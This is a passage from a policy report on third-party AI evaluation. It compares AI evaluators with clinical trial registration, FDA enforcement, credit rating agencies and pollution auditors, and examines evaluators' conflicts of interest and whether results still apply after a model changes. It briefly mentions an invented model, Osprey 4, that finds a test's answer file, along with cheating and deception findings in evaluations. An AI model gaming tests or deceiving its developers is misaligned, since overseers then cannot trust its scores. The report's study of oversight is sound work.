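Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had kept bad results from journals or journals had rejected them. Either way, the FDA had complete files and could make a well-informed decision about a drug, while doctors prescribed it based on a distorted literature. The FDA's reviews of the four newer drugs were on its website, but for the eight older ones Turner and colleagues used paper copies that other researchers had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. If an AI regulator received every test of Osprey 4 and published none of them, Calder's customers would be in the same position as those doctors.

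### What registration changed

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American register of clinical trials, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2005 the registration rate rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 law then made registering and reporting results compulsory for many trials. The journals' success suggests that insurers or large customers could likewise get AI developers to register tests in advance, without waiting for a law.

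Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

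Selective publication is an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all trials this large. Kaplan and Irvin suspected that researchers had been choosing their main measure after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to present those as the main results, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

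The study can't show that registration caused the change. Because every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, so a new treatment had less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as a switch to tougher comparisons, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo.

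Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 unsuccessful ones (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately reported only 11% of unsuccessful trials (four of 37, though the 2008 paper counted three of 36). Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effects by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. For the two newest drugs, the researchers found no bias. They thought the new rules had probably played a major role, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

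The list of trials in the update also suggests that registration helped. Of the 30 trials, 22 had a number in a public register, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form. Six of the eight without a number stayed unpublished, including five unsuccessful trials of vilazodone. A doctor searching the journals would have found two trials of that drug, both positive, when the FDA had files on seven. But the unregistered trials may simply have been older, and run when companies felt less pressure to publish.

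Registration didn't guarantee accurate reporting either. One article combined two registered trials of desvenlafaxine that had failed on their main measure, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and highlighted a positive result. A register of AI tests should therefore include the scoring rule. If Fenwick had registered its plan to count as failures any runs in which Osprey 4 found the answer file, Calder couldn't later present the 58% or 54% score as the planned result.

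### Missed deadlines and unused fines

Under the 2007 law, a trial's sponsor, usually a company or university, must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Results are generally due a year after researchers finish collecting data on the main measure, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) explains. A sponsor can't avoid the deadline by stopping a trial early. It can ask for up to two more years if the FDA hasn't yet approved the product, or for an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster.

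Many sponsors have missed these deadlines. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials covered by the law's detailed rules. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving 36% with no results. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Compliance hadn't improved since July 2018.

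The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. Sponsors that ran many trials also complied much more often than those that ran few. Commercial motives to hide bad results therefore can't explain most of the problem, and some sponsors probably lacked staff who knew the rules. Leading AI developers should be able to meet a reporting deadline, but small companies and academic groups might need help.

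University trials confirm that registers can have large gaps even without a profit motive. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, some of which the law may not have covered. Researchers registered 64% of them in advance and put results in a register for 46%. They reported results somewhere for 81% within five years, so many results missing from the register were available in journals.

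A more recent figure is only slightly better than the 36% from 2019. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results in the register. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the FDA didn't say what period its analysis covered. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have submitted results that were still going through quality control.

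The FDA rarely punishes missed deadlines. It first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and can impose a fine if the sponsor doesn't act within 30 days. RAPS, a society for medical regulation professionals, reports that researchers found only 58 preliminary notices from 2013 to April 2021. That month the FDA sent its first formal notice, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

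The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored formal ones. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. By April 2026 the FDA had listed 232 recipients of preliminary notices and eight of formal ones. It sent two more noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

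The maximum fine is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The campaign group UAEM found that the FDA had never imposed a fine by the time it had issued five formal notices. Even if the FDA had fined all eight eventual recipients the maximum for a full year, the total would have been about $29 million, or less than $10,000 for each of the 3,000 trials without results. That is small compared with the value of hiding a failed trial of a profitable drug.

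UAEM's *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* found that preliminary notices improved compliance and that formal notices brought faster responses. The FDA chooses whom to warn, so the trials that received notices may not be typical. Still, the agency could probably have obtained many missing results just by sending more notices.

Studies that companies promise to finish after a product goes on sale have a similar problem. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many such studies of drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue. But research reported by RAPS in July 2026 found that companies had completed the studies required at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results. Both findings can be true because a company can finish a study years late. Customers may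 use an AI model for only a year or two, so a late result could be almost as bad as none.

### Government records that the public couldn't see

The National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential government record, has collected reports of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions involving American doctors since 1990. Insurers must report payments they make on a doctor's behalf, and hospitals must report restrictions of more than 30 days on a doctor's right to practise there. Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies to work with them and every two years afterwards, so a doctor with a bad record in one state can't hide it from a hospital by moving to another.

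Patients can't look up a doctor in the data bank. The public can get only data with the names removed, much like the anonymised AI incident totals that California and New York plan to publish. Confidentiality may make doctors and hospitals less resistant to reporting, but patients then have to rely on the hospital to act on what it finds there.

The reporting rules also give doctors a reason to keep their names out of settlements. If a patient's claim names only the hospital and the hospital pays, the doctor gets no entry, an arrangement often called the corporate shield. The payment is still reportable if the settlement required the patient to drop the doctor from the case, but an outsider may struggle to prove that. A hospital can also suspend a doctor for 30 days instead of 31 to avoid a report. An AI register could have similar loopholes. If it covered only incidents that led to a payment,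 Calder could avoid an entry for the deleted files by offering the customer a free year of Osprey 4 instead of money.

The FDA's records of faulty medical devices had a much larger gap. Manufacturers must report malfunctions that could cause serious harm, and the FDA publishes these reports in an online database. But from the late 1990s, the agency let some manufacturers send bulk summaries of well-known problems to an internal database instead. This saved FDA staff from reading thousands of nearly identical reports, but it hid the scale of some problems from doctors.

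Surgical staplers were the most striking case. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports, so a surgeon checking the public database would have seen about 1% of the total. Kaiser Health News revealed the practice in March 2019, and within months the FDA ended the programme and published more than five million old reports. The agency could have reduced the harm much earlier by adding a note to the public database wherever a manufacturer was also filing private summaries.

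Publishing a regulator's records can also change what companies say. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters explaining why it had declined to approve particular drugs. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that, according to analysts, companies had since become more forthcoming about such decisions because a published letter could contradict a misleading account. This is the analysts' impression, not a measured effect. The letters are often redacted to protect intellectual property, so the FDA could publish them without revealing every trade secret.

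### How AI companies respond to outside findings

A published finding protects people only if someone acts on it. Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for evidence that AI companies do so in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the material down in stages:

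1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.
2. Of these, 211 were bad results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. The researchers judged this by the developers' own published safety frameworks.
3. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

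A qualifying company response was found for 25 of the 179 findings (14%). To qualify, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. A general promise to take safety seriously wouldn't count.

This strict test certainly misses some fixes. Suppose Fenwick reported that Osprey 4 could break into computer networks, and Calder then added a filter. The study would count this as no response if Calder didn't announce the filter, or announced it without mentioning Fenwick. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about fixes, since describing a new safeguard could help attackers get around it. British and American government testers have found flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed after private reports. Findings from August 2026 were less than four months old when the study came out, so some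 companies may still have been working on them.

The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, at least among the findings studied. If they had dealt with half of the 154 without saying so publicly, the share without an adequate response would be 43%. That would still be high for problems that could matter under the companies' own safety frameworks. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether the true figure is 10%, 43% or 80%, which makes it hard for a customer to decide whether an old finding still applies.

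The study also can't include findings that developers persuaded evaluators not to publish, or flaws that evaluators reported only in private. Companies might have fixed these more often than published ones, because private reports usually go straight to the staff responsible, or less often, because nobody outside was watching.

Governments did little more than the companies. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings (19%) in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action. Most evaluators have no way to make a regulator respond to their warnings.

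The Belfer Center study compares these evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI could borrow formal procedures from those industries for getting access, responding to findings, fixing problems, checking the fixes and following up. The FDA, for example, can refuse to approve a drug until the company has dealt with the agency's objections, while an AI evaluator usually has to rely on publicity.

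The US National Transportation Safety Board is a milder model. It investigates accidents but can't order anyone to make changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether it will comply and give reasons if it refuses. The board publishes both the recommendation and the reply. Under a similar rule for AI, Calder could reject Fenwick's finding if it thought Fenwick was wrong, but an insurer could read Calder's reasons and decide who was right.

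*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a stronger duty for licensed private verifiers. After an unfavourable finding, the company would document what it had done and why, and send this to both the verifier and the public body that oversees it. The verifier would then retest the system, including for new problems the fix might have caused. The regulator would learn from the retest whether the fix had worked, which even a public statement from the company can't establish. Customers would see the findings relevant to their own work, but not the developer's trade secrets.

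### Which rules made a difference

Advance registration has the best evidence. The FDA could spot unpublished antidepressant trials and altered outcome measures because it had the companies' plans, and reporting improved after public registration became normal. In the economic model of disclosure, registration works by telling outsiders that a result exists. The medical evidence suggests the plan's details matter just as much, because researchers who couldn't hide a trial could still change what counted as success.

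Deadlines made it possible to count missing results, but they didn't make sponsors comply. Deadlines for AI would need to be much shorter than the one year allowed for drug trials. In the invented example, Fenwick finishes testing in March and Osprey 4 goes on sale in May, so a one-year limit could allow the results to come out after customers had moved on to Osprey 5. A deadline of 30 or 60 days from the last run would be more useful, with extra time for fixing dangerous flaws.

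Penalties have been the weakest part of the American system for drug trials. The law allows large fines but doesn't require the FDA to impose them. An AI law could avoid this problem by making a daily fine start automatically after a missed deadline, unless the regulator publishes its reasons for granting an extension.

There is less direct evidence for a duty to respond, because the Belfer study mostly measured what happens without one and had no comparison group of companies that had to reply. The argument for such a duty is that it would take little effort and would produce the missing evidence. If developers had to answer each serious finding within 90 days, researchers could tell which flaws companies had fixed privately and which they had ignored.

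## Whether an outside holder can be independent

The FDA gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the industries it regulates, but a drug company that dislikes the FDA's decisions can't take its application to another agency. AI developers, by contrast, usually decide who evaluates a model, what the evaluator can see and whether to invite it back. Even an evaluator with strong publication rights may therefore have reasons to write a gentler report.

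### How holders come to depend on developers

Payment is the most obvious tie that could compromise an outside holder's independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, and it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Even if the audit fee had been guaranteed, Andersen could still have lost the $27 million by upsetting Enron.

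An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on a developer for access to its models. If Calder stopped working with Fenwick, Fenwick could test Osprey 4 only after its release, and could never test the copy without safeguards. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on LessWrong, describes evaluators as the companies' subordinates for this reason. Developers also let evaluators use their models for free. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

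Individual employees have their own interests. Some evaluators used to work for a developer and may own shares they can't yet sell. Others may have close friends at the company they are assessing, or hope to work there.

Donors can tie an outside holder to an AI company less directly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the newsletter itbb, reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score three times. Relying on a few donors can also make an organisation fragile. The same newsletter reports that Redwood Research's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024.

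A developer can also influence a report by choosing who writes it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluator's team under the agreements the company announced in November. If a developer could pick evaluators who already shared its views, it wouldn't need to pressure them.

Other kinds of holder have different ties. Government institutes depend on politicians, who can dismiss their directors, and a marketplace that holds AI agents' records wants to keep those agents' owners as customers.

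### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies have faced most of these pressures for decades, and economists have studied the results closely. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds.

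Moody's switched to charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's. The rise was concentrated among bonds that brought in larger fees or had weaker credit. A general improvement in companies' finances is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

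Issuers who pay can also shop for ratings. An issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion, hires the most favourable and never mentions the others. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 60 out of 100, and three agencies each estimate it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the three scores will average about 68.5, or about 61.7 if the standard deviation is only 2.

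Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) used this reasoning to explain why ratings might become more inflated as investments become more complex. Agencies disagree more about a complex investment, so the issuer gains more by choosing among agencies. AI developers could also gain a lot by choosing among evaluators, because evaluators have few settled methods. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

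An agency can also lower its standards to win business, which economists call catering. Both practices may have contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. A fall in house prices caused many of the losses, so the downgrades alone don't prove that the agency inflated its ratings.

Researchers who studied individual securities disagree about which practice did more damage. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that agencies were more likely to downgrade securities with only one rating, which fits the idea that issuers had hidden worse opinions. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found the opposite pattern in collateralised debt obligations, which are investments assembled from many other debts. Top-rated slices defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had.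 The agencies had also raised ratings above their own models' results when a competitor used more lenient assumptions.

Publishing every preliminary rating would expose shopping but do little about catering, because all the published ratings might be too generous. More competition can make catering worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were less useful for predicting defaults.

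The prospect of a future job can also bias an evaluator. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies. A rule that covers only an evaluator's present job would not prevent this.

### What the later US rules changed

New York's Attorney General reached an agreement with the three largest credit rating agencies in June 2008. Issuers of home-loan securities would pay an agency for its initial review even if they didn't hire it to rate the security, and the agencies would disclose which securities they had reviewed. Investors could then see when an agency had reviewed a security but not rated it. Under a similar rule for AI, Fenwick would publish a list of every developer that had asked it for a preliminary opinion.

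Since 2010, a federal rule has required issuers of complex securities to give other rating agencies access to the data they give the one they hire. The other agencies can then publish their own ratings, but they rarely have, since nobody pays them for the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings, but didn't adopt that requirement.

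Further rules in 2014 require agencies to publish their rating histories, with a delay of up to a year for ratings paid for by issuers. Anyone can check how often an agency's top-rated bonds later defaulted. Agencies must also review an analyst's past work if the analyst leaves for a company they recently rated. The published histories give rating agencies a public track record of their own, which AI evaluators lack. Fenwick could publish a list of the models it judged low-risk, along with any serious incidents that followed.

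The rules left the main incentive in place, because issuers still choose and pay their agencies. Flynn and Ghent (2018) found that agencies entering the market for commercial mortgage securities after the crisis gave higher ratings than established ones. Greater legal liability didn't clearly help either. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings but also issued more false warnings. The agencies may have been protecting themselves from criticism rather than judging bonds more accurately.

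### The dispute over AI evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behaviour, thinks AI evaluation has a similar problem. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind the AEF-1 standard. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

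He asks readers to imagine oil companies supervised by groups whose charitable funding came from the oil industry. He also borrows a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less. His argument is about the field's structure and how it looks to the public, and he doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator changed to please a donor.

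People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists among the standards its staff helped to write. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then argued that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps:

| Subject | AEF-1's rule | The gap | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Evaluators state whether staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and job offers | A member of a METR team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company |
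| Control | The developer may not control the evaluator | A competitor may, although the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI |

Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still owns the shares. He also criticises AEF-1's treatment of family ties, future access and donors who have stakes in AI companies.

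Other fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing drug company discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. AEF-1 could easily adopt both rules. It already has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own disclosure. But a reader who saw only METR's answer of "No" to the employment question wouldn't have known about the talks.

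METR published its report on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but some investors may have welcomed it. The finding is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the job talks influenced the report.

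METR's main defence of its independence is that it doesn't take AI companies' money. It says it is funded by donations and can't accept any from employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR can therefore survive without developers' fees.

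Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That doesn't fully answer the point about investors, because METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, according to itbb. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with staff at these companies.

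METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report despite these ties, but readers can't tell whether it softened any other criticisms.

Evaluators also say that few people can do this work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Anka Reuel replied that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too, though they would need access to unreleased ones.

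The scarcity of qualified people is a good reason not to ban everyone with past ties, but it does little to justify keeping those ties undisclosed. For example, a former Calder engineer could help Fenwick understand Osprey 4's training while someone else wrote the conclusions.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

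Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Another partnership between the two companies promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that their press releases about the evaluation work didn't address the potential conflict of interest.

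The open letter on embedded evaluators came out on the day Anthropic announced the deal, and Accenture doesn't appear to meet the letter's condition on other business with Anthropic. In October Anthropic itself said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture may depend less on Anthropic than the size of the deal suggests. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of it. As a large customer, Accenture also has bargaining power that a small nonprofit lacks. The more serious conflict is that Accenture helps clients adopt Claude, and a damaging report could make that harder. Accenture could reduce this conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators and their pay separate from the sales business, but the firm's leaders would still have an interest in both.

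Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed. It would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. It was also discussing a pilot with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the firings, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person.

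The researchers dispute the company's account. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang said she had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The three told The Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled. They had also raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control.

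OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In their statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, they denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They didn't identify the additional breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

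The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. People might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or to protect their privacy. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that The Wall Street Journal didn't link the firings to that work.

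The dismissals could make outside evaluation harder even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) also expected people to speak less freely, whatever had happened. Employees who don't know which conversations could cost them their jobs may avoid evaluators altogether.

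Clear written rules would help. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architecture. That rule protects the kind of secret at issue in the OpenAI case and makes clear what employees can safely discuss.

### Removing the dependence

The best evidence on remedies comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

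Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Emissions are also much easier to measure again than the risk that an AI model will deceive its developer.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar system for AI. Developers would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The largest companies would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They could probably afford more, since Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but developers might still gain influence over it if they could stop contributing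 at any time.

Pooling the money doesn't achieve much if developers still choose the evaluators. Suppose one of ten qualified evaluators is lenient. If Calder can choose, it will hire that one, and the other nine will see that leniency wins business. If evaluators are assigned at random, Calder gets the lenient one only 10% of the time, and the others gain no business by lowering their standards.

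After the financial crisis, the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study. The SEC completed it in 2012 and never created the board. For AI, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, provides for government-licensed verifiers. Freedman, whose organisation helped draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing could exclude the worst evaluators, but a developer might still hire the most lenient licensed one.

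Koivula and Tlaie would also limit how long an evaluator can work with one developer. An evaluator that knows its contract can't be renewed has less reason to please the developer. But it takes time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and there are few qualified replacements. In financial auditing, US law requires a new lead partner every five years but lets the company keep the same firm. AI evaluators could rotate their project leaders in the same way.

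| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fees from the company under review | The developer's power over access |
| Assignment by a neutral body | The developer's choice of evaluator, and the reward for leniency | Staff ties and shared donors |
| Compulsory rotation | The hope of a renewed contract, and friendships that develop over time | The hope of a job at the company |
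| Published evidence | None directly, but readers can check whether the conclusion is fair | Gaps in what the developer supplied |
| Several competing holders | Reliance on a single evaluator's judgement | The reward for leniency, if the developer chooses among them |

Several evaluators work best when they all examine the same system and each publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI's four assessors cover different subjects, so readers can't compare their answers to a single question. If Calder had to let both Fenwick and a second evaluator test Osprey 4's hacking ability, each would know that the other's report could show its own was too generous. Evaluators with the same donors might still make the same mistakes, so including a university or government team would help.

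None of these measures stops a developer from refusing access. A neutral body could assign Fenwick and pay it from a common fund, but Fenwick would still need Calder's permission to do the evaluation. A law could require Calder to admit the assigned evaluator and give it a minimum level of access, with a judge or regulator deciding any disputes. Fenwick could then publish a critical report without worrying that Calder would refuse to let it back in.

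## Whether a record still applies after a system changes or changes owner

Even a complete record from an independent evaluator describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. Fenwick tested Osprey 4 in March, but Calder kept changing it until May, will continue to change it after the release, and may later sell it. A customer who reads Fenwick's report in December has to decide which findings still apply.

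### What a record is about

The answer depends on what the record describes, which could be a set of weights, a configured product, an agent or a company.

| Subject | What it consists of | Changes that can make a record out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Further training or compression |
| Configured product | Weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and serving software | A change to any of these, often under the same name |
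| Agent | A configured product with its own identity, memory and operator | All of the above, new memories or a new operator |
| Company | Staff, procedures and incentives | Departures, a takeover or a new safety policy |

A single product may run on several sets of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models. Customers who reach a usage limit get smaller versions. A test of the reasoning model is therefore weak evidence about an answer from a smaller one, and the mix of models answering requests can change from week to week without a new release.

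Different results also go out of date at different times. If Calder adds a new safety filter to Osprey 4, Fenwick's 50% hacking score still applies because it came from a copy without safeguards, but any test of how often the public version refuses dangerous requests is out of date. If Calder instead gives the model a better tool for scanning networks, the hacking score may be too low even though the weights are the same. New instructions could make the agent more or less careful with customers' files.

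Developers have an interest in how broadly people apply a test result. In August 2026 Anthropic responded to unfavourable findings from AISI by pointing out that AISI had tested a setup with the normal safeguards off, not the production model. OpenAI said the test conditions didn't represent daily use, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. Both replies are reasonable on their own, but OpenAI has also argued that reassuring test results covered a version it hadn't tested.

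### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model on 5 December 2024. OpenAI (2024) lists two checkpoints in the web version of the system card. Staff tested for severe risks on a "near-final" checkpoint, which outside red-teamers also used. OpenAI ran its other safety tests, such as those for harmful content, on the released version. A PDF of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) with the same date states that the production model's scores may vary slightly, but its section on the scope of testing doesn't list the checkpoints.

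OpenAI said in its defence that the base model hadn't changed. Between the two checkpoints, it had made small improvements in how well o1 followed instructions and kept to a requested format, and it judged that the earlier results still applied. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, repeated the argument in May 2025. According to NBC Los Angeles, he said such minor changes wouldn't have caused a significant jump in intelligence or reasoning, so they didn't require new tests. He accepted that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

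In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the card mostly wasn't about the model people were using. He also thought o1's scores on the severe-risk tests were too low to believe, even for an earlier checkpoint, which suggests that the testers hadn't drawn out its full abilities.

Heidecke was probably right that a little extra training doesn't turn a weak reasoner into a strong one. But many tests for dangerous abilities require a model to follow long instructions and produce commands in an exact format, and those were the skills OpenAI had improved. Rerunning a sample of the tasks on the released version would have shown whether the improvements changed the results. OpenAI did more for its next model. The *o3-mini System Card* says that all results came from the final model except the red-teaming and two persuasion tests, which used a near-final checkpoint.

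Later evidence shows that updates can matter a great deal or hardly at all. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which kept the same name. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and the earlier one did so in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions could show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed an industrial simulation that the earlier one had never completed, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

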